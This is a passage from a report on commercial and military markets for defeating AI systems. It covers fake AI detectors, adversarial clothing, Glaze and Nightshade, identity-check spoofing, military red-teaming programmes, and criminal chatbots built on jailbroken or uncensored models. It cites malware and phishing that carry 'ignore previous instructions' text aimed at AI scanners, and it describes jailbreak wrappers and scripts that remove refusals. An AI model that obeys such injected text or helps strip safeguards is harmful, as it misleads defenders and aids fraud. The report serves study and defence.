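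Some companies exploit this fear by telling people that their writing looks AI-generated and then selling them a fix. In March 2026 AFP's fact-checkers tested three websites, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, with human-written text in four languages. According to AFP's story, *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (The Star, 2026), all three wrongly reported high levels of AI content, even in passages from a Hungarian classic of 1916. JustDone reported "88% AI content" in a human-written news report and offered to remove it for up to $9.99. JustDone and Refinely seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggests that their scores came from a script rather than from analysing the text.

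JustDone replied that no detector could guarantee complete accuracy and that its free version used a lighter model. TextGuard said its results were accurate "within our technology". Debora Weber-Wulff, an academic who studies detection software, told AFP that the sites were scams whose humanizers often return nonsense. Pro-government influencers in Hungary circulated screenshots of JustDone's scores to support a false claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

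### Clothing and plates that confuse cameras

Products that defeat cameras are harder to make because they face the difficulties of any physical attack, and clothing also folds. *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a person could avoid detection by YOLOv2, a widely used object detector, by holding a printed square in front of their body. The researchers had optimised the pattern to lower the detector's confidence that a person was present. The camera still recorded the person, and a human guard could easily have seen them.

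Patterns meant to fool detectors are less reliable on fabric than on cardboard. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues designed a pattern that allowed for cloth wrinkling as the wearer moves. It evaded detection 74 per cent of the time in digital tests and 57 per cent when somebody wore the shirt. The designers ran these tests themselves, against a detector they had chosen and could study in full. The buyer of a patterned jumper usually doesn't know what software a camera runs, and an operator can replace that software without changing the camera.

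Some fashion labels sell clothes designed to confuse surveillance systems. The Italian company Cap_able sells knitwear with computed patterns and has demonstrated it against detectors from the YOLO family. In 2019 the designer Kate Rose introduced clothes covered in images of licence plates, meant to fill plate-reading systems with junk records. Her designs don't hide the wearer, and they make the database only slightly less useful unless many people wear them.

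Drivers have a more direct interest in stopping plate readers. In 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician with a popular YouTube channel, demonstrated a plate overlay with a computed pattern that stopped software from reading the number but left it legible to people. He used equipment he had set up himself, so the demonstration is little evidence of how often the overlay would work on a passing car at night. Police might still find a vehicle whose plate could not be read, because Flock Safety, which supplies cameras to many American police forces, lets officers search by make, colour and features such as roof racks. Using an overlay also adds a legal risk, since Florida now punishes drivers who obscure their plates from cameras.

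Products that defeat cameras can also go out of date. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up patterns that defeated a common face detector by breaking up the contrasts it relied on. Neural networks later replaced that detector, and Harvey warns against expecting the original looks to work on them.

### Tools that protect artists' images

The usual threat to artists is style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator on a few dozen of their works and then produces imitations. The two best-known defences, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the University of Chicago and are free.

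Artists can use Glaze to make small changes to a picture before publishing it. A person sees nearly the same picture, but a model that trains on it learns the wrong style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues reported in *Glaze* (2023) that the tool disrupted mimicry of an artist's style more than 92 per cent of the time under normal conditions and more than 85 per cent of the time against attempts to get round it.

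Nightshade is a poisoning tool that changes a picture so that a model trained on it links it to the wrong concept. For example, a model trained on altered pictures of dogs may learn that dogs look like cats. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Nightshade*, found that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could spoil a large image generator's response to one chosen prompt. So few can be enough because only a small fraction of a training set, which may contain billions of pictures, illustrates any given concept. The developers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed work, not to break models for its own sake.

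Later research has weakened the case for both. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They found that cheap, widely available image processing let a mimic produce imitations that human judges found convincing. The Glaze team released an update, but Hönig and colleagues point out that updates can't strengthen the protection on copies people have already saved. Anyone can keep such a copy until a better way to remove the protection appears.

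Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) went further with *LightShed*, a system that learns what the protective changes look like and subtracts them. It recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98 per cent of the time. A developer can blunt a poisoning attack just by dropping the recognised pictures from the training set. That would suit artists who only want their work left out, but those who rely on Glaze to stop a determined imitator have much weaker protection than the original results suggested.

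### Services against remote identity checks

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask a new customer to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. Software compares the two and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. A criminal who defeats the check can open an account in a stolen or invented name, then use it to launder money or take out loans.

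In a presentation attack, the attacker holds an object such as a mask or a screen up to the camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds video straight into the checking software. Face-swap programs make injection attacks more useful because the false face can turn or blink on request.

These products cost little compared with what an account can be worth. In 2024 the security firm Cato Networks described a kit, sold to criminals for $629 a year, that combined fake documents with matching face videos. The seller's promotional video showed the kit opening an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, but an advertisement is weak evidence that it works. There is better evidence for a cheaper product. Earlier that year a 404 Media reporter paid $15 for a computer-made image of an identity document and used it to pass the identity check at another exchange, OKX.

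Real institutions do face such attempts. Group-IB, another security firm, investigated an Indonesian lender in 2024 and counted more than 1,100 attempts to get past its loan-application checks with faked faces. The count doesn't measure how many worked. Vendors' growth figures are even harder to use. iProov, which sells face verification, reported that face-swap attacks rose by 300 per cent in 2024, but without a starting number, the increase could be a few cases or a great many.

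Companies that run identity checks have started to examine the device as well as the face, looking for signs that a video didn't come from a real camera. This makes them less dependent on spotting fake faces, because they may catch a fake video even when the face looks real. A European technical specification published in 2024 sets out how laboratories should test for injection attacks, in which fake video is fed into the system in place of the camera's.

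### Malware and phishing built to pass AI scanners

Malware sellers have offered evasion as a service since long before scanners used machine learning. A packer wraps a malicious program in an outer layer that hides its contents until it runs. In 2024, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, described a packing service that charged $20 per file and had handled more than 2,000 malicious programs.

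Sellers can tune their packers without knowing how a scanner works. They submit a file to many scanners, change it if any of them flags it, and try again. This black-box method works on both learned models and older rule-based scanners. Criminals avoid public scanning sites, which share samples with security companies, and have paid for private ones instead. In May 2025 American and Dutch authorities seized the domains of AVCheck, one of the largest private scanning sites, and of associated packing services.

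Malware scanners that rely only on machine learning can be misled by harmless additions to a file. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus product from Cylance that relied heavily on a machine-learning model. When they added harmless material to malicious files, without changing what the files did, the model rated most of their samples as safe. Cylance issued a fix. A scanner that also monitors what a program does once it starts would not depend on that score alone.

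The newest variety of evasive malware contains text meant to mislead language models. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes malware with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and report that the file was clean. The researchers tested it on two OpenAI models, and it failed on both. The program also looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment. Later that year, Koi Security found a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, with a line telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate. The line had no effect when the package ran.

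Phishing emails have carried similar text. In August 2025 a security researcher who publishes as Anurag described a message that imitated a Gmail password warning and hid a long set of instructions from the recipient. The instructions seemed designed to make an AI system analysing the email reason at length about irrelevant things. Anurag did not show that they had fooled a scanner. But adding such text takes an attacker almost no effort, so the technique could spread even if it seldom works.

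## Military demand for counter-AI

Armed forces want to defeat their opponents' AI because weapons have begun to depend on it. An ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to its operator, so a defender can stop it by jamming the link. Machine vision makes drones much less vulnerable to jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, it lets a drone store an image of its target and stay locked on while the target moves. Russia and Ukraine have both been working on such drones since at least mid-2023. Where jamming fails, a defender may still be able to mislead the drone's software.

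The number of AI systems worth attacking is growing. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* estimates that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. There seems to be no comparable estimate of counter-AI spending, much of which is secret or hard to separate from spending on older camouflage and electronic warfare work.

### A market with few buyers

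A firm that makes counter-AI for armed forces may have one customer, which writes the specification and pays for the research before there is a product, whereas a humanizer company can sell the same subscription to thousands of students. HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, lists 51 bids for a two-year, $3.9 million award that went to BAE Systems in February 2026.

Secrecy also makes counter-AI products hard for buyers to evaluate. A countermeasure loses value once the opponent has seen it and retrained its model, so sellers can't advertise what works. Buyers usually can't test the product on the real target either, because they don't have access to that model. Because of this secrecy, the public record consists mostly of research programmes and contains little about what armies have bought for use in war.

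### GARD and open code

DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. Existing defences worked only against the particular attacks they were designed for, and GARD was meant to find defences that would work against broad classes of attack. Intel led one of the teams, with Georgia Tech, under a four-year contract that Intel described only as "multimillion-dollar".

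DARPA (2021) publicised GARD's testing tools in December of that year, and anyone can download them. They include Armory, a test platform that runs attacks against a defence in repeatable scenarios, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which GARD paid to improve. DARPA's *GARD* page also lists APRICOT, a set of photographs for studying printed attack patterns, and some sample defences from Google for researchers to practise on. GARD's manager, quoted by MeriTalk, defended this openness by saying that cryptography had improved because outsiders were allowed to attack it.

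GARD was winding down by 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office, though this is harder for outsiders to check than the testing code.

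IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, published its work as DARPA did. In 2019 it started a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. NIST ran the programme's tests and released many of the test models to the public.

### SABER and field testing

DARPA opened bidding for GARD's best-known successor in March 2025. The solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a 24-month programme to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. The attackers get no passwords, no hidden access and no copy of the model in advance. They may put printed patterns in the landscape, interfere with sensors, or break into a database and poison the training data. They may not hack the steering directly, because the attack has to work through the AI.

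There are two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second they try to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA scores them with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The θs are weights that add up to 1.

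Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 km/h to 4, so that P is 0.4, and suppose T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. If performance has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.4, and the score is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 per cent above its starting level by the ninth month, in this case to 3.5. The team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to about 1.7 km/h, or by leaving it at 4 km/h and cutting both the time and the cost by 57 per cent. A higher score may therefore mean a cheaper or faster attack rather than a more damaging one. This is sensible for a battlefield where a pattern that takes a month to produce may arrive too late.

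DARPA told bidders only that the budget was "limited", but three contracts are public. Besides BAE's, BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* page lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced one for $4 million in May. The three total about $12.6 million, though there may be other contracts.

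DARPA keeps SABER much more secret than GARD, with good reason. Participants in SABER's field experiments need a security clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). An enemy would learn little about any particular weapon from a library of attacks on public models, but could learn much of how to stop a particular vehicle from a record of what had stopped it before.

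SABER funds work on attacks, although its programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, presented it as protection for American troops. "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure," he said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA told bidders that it was interested in finding weaknesses and "not interested in defense", and that ways to attack an enemy's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope". It named US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations, among the intended recipients of the results. The toolkit is as dual-use as the attack code on GitHub, but the government controls who gets a copy.

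The first exercise will end in about February 2027 if the original schedule, counted from the February 2026 contracts, still holds. Some of the money is also going back to universities. In 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation asked academics for ideas for AI Forge, a joint programme whose topics include adversarial robustness, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*.

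### Chinese military writing

Chinese strategists wrote about attacking an opponent's information systems well before modern AI reached the battlefield. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study by Jeffrey Engstrom based on Chinese-language military publications, describes a theory in which an army wins by paralysing the enemy's whole system of operations. The army does this by disrupting the flow of information, attacking command posts and sensors, and slowing the cycle of finding a target, striking it and checking the result. Software that picks out targets is part of that cycle, so deceiving it would fit the theory well, but so would jamming the sensor or bombing the command post. The theory gives no special place to adversarial machine learning.

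Chinese defence experts also doubt that their forces have the data, sensors and networks that military AI needs, or that commanders can trust its output. Sam Bresnick of CSET describes these doubts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), which reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. According to the Belfer Center, China has nonetheless made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technology, an official part of its plan to modernise its forces by 2035. Adopting more AI gives its opponents more to attack. Journal articles are weak evidence of what China has built, though they are a reasonable guide to what officers and academics are thinking about.

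### Deception in Ukraine

Decoys are much older than machine vision. Comiter compares attacks on AI to the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up in 1944 to suggest an invasion near Calais. In August 2022 American and Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. The officials had an interest in saying so, and by their account the decoys fooled people watching drone footage rather than software. Inflatech, a Czech company that makes inflatable tanks and launchers, says its products also imitate the heat and radar signatures of real ones. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish that the decoys fool target-recognition software.

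The first widely discussed case of deception aimed at machines involved car tyres. A satellite image from August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres covering its wings. Journalists at *The War Zone* suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the image of a target with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when tyres are placed on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore's remark, which *The War Zone* treated as confirmation, supports the idea that tyres can defeat some models, but Moore was talking about computer vision in general and gave no figures for the missiles that Ukraine was firing.

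*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of Russian military trucks with white zebra stripes or swirls painted over their usual dark green, even on the wheels. The painted trucks appeared in 2026, as Ukraine was stepping up attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones used in those attacks, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000 and can fly itself into a target its operator has picked, possibly from objects its AI has flagged.

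Two outside specialists told RFE/RL that the paint could work. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, said it pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the classifier learned from. The stripes are a much cruder method than a computed adversarial pattern, because they require no optimisation and no knowledge of the model. Humphreys also thought any one paint scheme would not work for long. The drone's developers would need thousands of images of painted trucks to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

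Other observers doubted that the stripes would work. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), a pro-war Russian channel said they were unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones, though only use in practice could confirm this. Newdick pointed out that the scheme may not work against infrared cameras, that many drones still have a human operator, and that a striped truck is easier for that operator to spot. Developers could also train drone software to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

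The photographs show that Russian troops are painting trucks. The purpose is inferred, but the inference is well supported because Russian bloggers give the same explanation. The paint's effect is unknown. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defence technology, said only that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. None of these accounts compares losses of painted and unpainted trucks, and even that comparison would be hard to interpret if the painted trucks drove on more dangerous roads.

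### Does counter-AI favour weaker states?

A country that can't afford advanced military AI might still be able to afford attacks that make an opponent's AI fail. Comiter's example of a terrorist with $1.50 worth of tape is an early version of this idea. The former CIA official writing in The Cipher Brief adds that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect against all of them. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a pattern on a vehicle that makes a drone mistake the vehicle for civilian infrastructure.

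DARPA is much more cautious about the evidence. Its SABER solicitation says that most demonstrations gave attackers full access to the model and "pristine control" of its inputs. They therefore show the most damage an attack could do, and it is an open question whether an attack would do that much in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

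The photographs in GARD's APRICOT collection are some of the better evidence on this point. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) computed patterns against three object detectors, printed them, and took more than 1,000 pictures of them in public places, from various distances and angles and in different light. They found it very hard to keep the patterns working in such conditions. The patterns still sometimes made a detector report the intended false object, mostly when they had been designed for that detector and occasionally when they had been designed for another. This supports the sceptics about reliability, but it doesn't rule out transfer to an unfamiliar model.

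Cruder tricks have worked better. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days tuning a detection system on US Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. They had no access to the model and spent almost nothing. However, the system was a prototype with a narrow training set, and its engineers could presumably have quickly added examples of these tricks to the data.

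The claim that counter-AI is cheap holds for crude methods, at least until the other side retrains its models. It is doubtful that this helps weaker states. In the best-documented case, Russia, the larger power, is painting its trucks, while Ukraine is flying the inexpensive drones. The advantage also goes to whichever side collects new images and updates its software faster. That might be a small country with good engineers, though being poor would not help it.

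The argument that an attacker needs to find only one weakness is also less persuasive on a battlefield than in computer security, because the attacker may have to overcome every obstacle to succeed. A printed pattern has to work from changing angles and in changing light, and it may have to fool a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, and then a human operator. DARPA warned SABER's bidders that they would have to deal with several sensors at once.

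Computed attacks also need skilled people and some knowledge of the target, which favours states with laboratories and intelligence services. But a poorer state can get that knowledge in two ways. If an army builds its system on an open-weight model, its opponent can download the same model and practise on it. An army that recovers a crashed drone with its computer intact may also be able to copy the model from it, and SABER's rules allow its attackers to extract models this way. With a copy, the attacker no longer has to hope that a pattern designed for another model will transfer, although the pattern still has to work outdoors. SABER will test attackers with four levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to what DARPA calls "hidden-box". Comparing the results would give the best evidence yet of how much a captured drone helps an attacker, if DARPA allows anyone to publish them.

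## Illicit chatbots and stolen access to AI models

An illicit AI service is a chatbot or tool sold for criminal use. Criminals mostly want a general-purpose model that will help with whatever they ask, at a price a small-time fraudster can afford, whereas armed forces pay contractors to defeat one particular kind of system. Training a capable model would cost far more than the sellers of these services seem to earn, and nearly every service researchers have managed to examine runs on someone else's model.

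### From the model to the buyer

Kriminal, a chatbot that researchers analyzed in 2026, is easy to trace because its operator left a list of suppliers in the code its website sends to every visitor's browser. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* uses that list to reconstruct how the business works.

The operator gets most of the answers from Grok, a commercial model made by xAI, and pays for them as any xAI customer would. For some tasks the site instead uses Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. A wrapper, software that sits between Kriminal's customers and the model, adds a jailbreak to each request and presents the answer under Kriminal's name. It also adds web search and, for the highest-paying customers, versions of the chatbot for jobs such as tracing money or inventing identities.

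The operator advertises Kriminal on the open web and on a cybercrime network, describing it there as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Customers pay in cryptocurrency through a processor that doesn't check who they are. A limited version is free, and four subscriptions run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. The site has a status page and a log of updates, like a legitimate software company's. Other sellers offer private support channels or deliver the service through the messaging app Telegram, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026).

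In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports that Kriminal's code and the chatbot's own answer when researchers asked which model it was both link it to Grok. The code is stronger evidence, because an operator can make a chatbot give any name. The code also includes Anthropic's Claude as an option for long documents, but doesn't show how the operator gets access to it.

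Kriminal's home page lists more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody outside the site has checked these figures. If they are true and cover the site's whole history, the average user has sent about eight messages. At the listed price of ten cents each, the messages would have brought in $1,840 in total.

### Where sellers get a model

A seller who jailbreaks a commercial model, as Kriminal's operator does, can offer a strong model without owning any hardware. But the seller has to pay for every request and depends on a supplier that could close the account or train the model to resist that jailbreak.

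An uncensored model is an open-weight model with no effective guardrails. Sellers can run one on their own or rented computers, where no AI company can cut them off, or they can sell the software itself. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes an advertisement for APEX AI, an attack-planning tool that each buyer installs on a private machine. On another forum, a seller who may have been the same person offered a service with nearly the same name for $100 a month and, unusually, admitted that it was "regular artificial intelligence."

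Buyers of stolen access can use a model at someone else's expense until the account's owner or the AI company notices. Stolen access doesn't remove the model's guardrails, so a buyer who wants malware usually still needs a jailbreak.

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* finds that criminals are moving towards uncensored models. They know that commercial models are better, but they complain that jailbreaks keep failing. One Russian-speaking user wrote of the GPT models, "It's been unusable for a long time now." ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect guardrails can still be worth having because they push criminals onto weaker models. The report relies on selected forum posts and doesn't measure how common the shift is, but the reasoning is sound. The benefit depends on how far uncensored models lag behind commercial ones, and that gap keeps closing as developers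 release better open-weight models.

### The first wave of services

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this market in *Malla*, short for "malicious LLM (large language model) applications". They searched nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. Only 25 of those listings advertised a malicious LLM service, and together they offered 14 different services.

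The study is often cited for its 212 examples of misuse, but only 14 were for sale, so the trade it found was small. The other 198 were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. Lin and colleagues counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer to a malicious request.

The chatbots cost from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month. Lin and colleagues compare these prices with $399 for a ready-made computer worm and conclude that the chatbots were a cheaper source of malicious code. But the worm was a finished program, while the code from the chatbots might not run.

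To test quality, the researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements and submitted each one to every service three times. This should have favoured the sellers, who had presumably picked examples that worked. The table shows the results for seven of the nine services they obtained.

| Service | Price | Model inside | Requests for code that produced a program that compiled | Requests for phishing emails that produced a readable one |
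|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

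Price did not predict quality. Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's models, some of them older models with few guardrails. Antivirus scanners missed nearly all the code that compiled. Two security professionals checked 30 of the programs the scanners missed and found that 26 were malicious, with functions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

The services did much worse at attacking specific targets. Lin and colleagues asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system and got 50, of which 22 compiled. They ran all 22 against an installed copy of the vulnerable system, and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

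The chatbots' phishing emails were also no more convincing than those criminals were already sending. In a test with 83 American adults, participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. The participants saw no sender addresses and were generally suspicious, mistaking more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing.

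Some sellers took payment and delivered nothing. Lin and colleagues describe paying for ten services and receiving seven. They never got access to WormGPT, FraudGPT or BLACKHATGPT. WormGPT and FraudGPT had received the most publicity. They obtained two more services as free samples. Another seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. The sellers' own listing pages carried no scam reports, although buyers were complaining about WormGPT and FraudGPT elsewhere on the forums.

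By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, a routine change that affected all its customers.

### How much WormGPT earned

Lin and colleagues also estimated WormGPT's revenue. They found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that the seller used only for this service, and counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They put the total at $28,325, which has become a standard figure for how lucrative the trade is.

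The figure is almost certainly too high. The paper values the Bitcoin payments, 0.2414 bitcoin, at $26,783 and the Ethereum payments, 2.41 ether, at $1,542. That implies prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether, when bitcoin traded between roughly $25,000 and $30,000 and ether traded well over $1,500. The two dollar amounts look like the prices of one bitcoin and one ether that autumn, which somebody seems to have added together without multiplying by the number of coins. At the prices of the time, the payments were worth about $10,000 to $12,000.

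Even the lower sum may include payments from buyers who got nothing in return, since Rapid7 dates WormGPT's shutdown to August 2023 but money kept arriving until 12 September. The sum could also be too low, because the seller may have had other addresses that the researchers didn't find.

### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

Zilong Lin, who led the Malla study, also led the largest study of the uncensored models used to build illicit chatbots. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. By June 2024, the site already held more than 700,000 language models. Each takes at least ten minutes to install, so testing them all on one machine would take over 13 years.

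The team instead looked at what each model was built from. People who publish a model often name the older model they started from and the data they used to retrain it. One model's page, for example, didn't mention guardrails, but it listed an uncensored parent model and a dataset known to contain harmful material, so the model was probably uncensored too.

To apply this reasoning at scale, the researchers gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 related datasets. They arranged them in a graph, a network in which each model or dataset is a point and a line runs from each parent to whatever people made from it. A neural network then computed a new description of every point v from its neighbours u:

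h′<sub>v</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> α<sub>vu</sub> W h<sub>u</sub>

Here h<sub>u</sub> is a list of numbers representing the contents of u's page, W is a set of weights found in training, and α<sub>vu</sub> is the share of v's attention that goes to its neighbour u. The shares add up to 1. If a model has an uncensored parent with a share of 0.7 and a harmless dataset with a share of 0.3, its new description comes mostly from the parent, and the network will tend to label the model uncensored. The researchers trained the network on 2,436 models they had labelled, half of them uncensored, and 171 labelled datasets.

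The network labelled 11,598 of the models uncensored. Its labels matched the researchers' own almost 99 per cent of the time, but the researchers' labels came largely from what developers had written on their pages, so the match rate doesn't establish how the models behave.

The team sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models that it had classed as uncensored and 22 that it had classed as censored. The first group answered 69 per cent of the requests on average and the second group 23 per cent. The gap confirms that the labels reflect a real difference, but "uncensored" is a matter of degree, since those models still refused almost a third of the requests. The uncensored models answered 89 per cent of requests about malware but only 40 per cent of those for adult content. The team chose the 84 by drawing 12 models made by each of four methods and then adding the models from which those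 descended, so they were not a simple random sample.

Many of the 11,598 models never had guardrails to remove. The most downloaded, at nearly 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the basic model that the French company Mistral released for other developers to build on. The list also includes GPT-Neo-125m, an early model with 5.7 million downloads that is so small it can barely hold a conversation. At an average of 15,461 downloads per model, the total is about 179 million, and the ten most popular models account for about 85 million of that. Nine of those ten are general-purpose or coding models from ordinary developers, and the tenth, Pygmalion, is for role-play.

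The download figures therefore mostly measure how popular open-weight models are and, like those for attack toolkits, provide little information about crime. The monthly count of new uncensored models is more informative, and it rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Developers can now remove a model's refusals without retraining it by finding and suppressing the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Scripts that automate this are easy to find.

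Much of the demand is for sexual content rather than help with crime. Of 188 AI applications the team found through public directories, 52 ran on uncensored models, and erotic role-play was one of the main uses. One such site reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The team found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Some experienced members of those forums were teaching newcomers to build their own replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT, which probably made such tools harder to sell.

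### The services on sale in 2026

Anyone can now sell a tool under the name WormGPT. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes how the security firm Cato Networks examined two such tools in 2025 and traced one to Grok and the other to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Rapid7 says the newer versions share no code with the original. ReliaQuest found one for sale at $15 or $50 a month, well below the original's price of €109.

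Newer brands make bigger claims. MessiahGPT offers 50 free queries, then charges from $8 a month. It advertises a model with no ethical limits, trained from scratch on material that includes dark web archives. Trellix accepts that this is not just a jailbroken commercial model, but says outsiders can't verify the technical claims. Scepticism seems wiser, because at $8 a month a seller would need an enormous number of customers to pay for training a competitive model.

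Luciferus, a chatbot sold as an uncensored alternative to ChatGPT and Claude, appeared on a Russian-language hacking forum in August 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an investigation by the security firm Sophos. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The forum post listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website charged $22, $34.75 and $47.14 for plans with different names. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works.

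Some sellers describe the same product differently to different audiences. MessiahGPT's forum advertisement offered ransomware and phishing kits, but its public website now promotes coding and security testing, according to eSecurity Planet's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*. The maker of another well-known chatbot, Xanthorox, publishes documentation on GitHub and video guides on YouTube. TrendAI's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* notes that the maker describes the product as a tool for ethical hacking and forbids criminal use. Such statements are easy to make, but the product alone can't disprove them because uncensored models are dual-use.

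Researchers from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of a service sold as an AI for hackers, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from December. The service ran on an ordinary open-weight Mistral model, with a system prompt instructing it to act as an AI without restrictions. It based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. Two of its advertised features, automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, did not exist.

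More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. The researchers found that access to ordinary models under such labels sells for $60 to $700. If each of the 200 paid once, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000. The range is wide because the prices cover the whole market rather than this one service, and repeat payments would raise the total. Most of the 4,000 were presumably curious or wanted something free, so registrations are a poor measure of criminal use.

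Buyers have little protection against this fraud. They can't complain to the police, and few could tell a specialized hacking model from an ordinary model with a system prompt written to make it sound like one. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services, though it says some do provide uncensored answers.

### Reselling access

Other sellers engage in access reselling, which means they sell access to a commercial model through stolen, shared or disguised accounts, and the buyer knows which model to expect.

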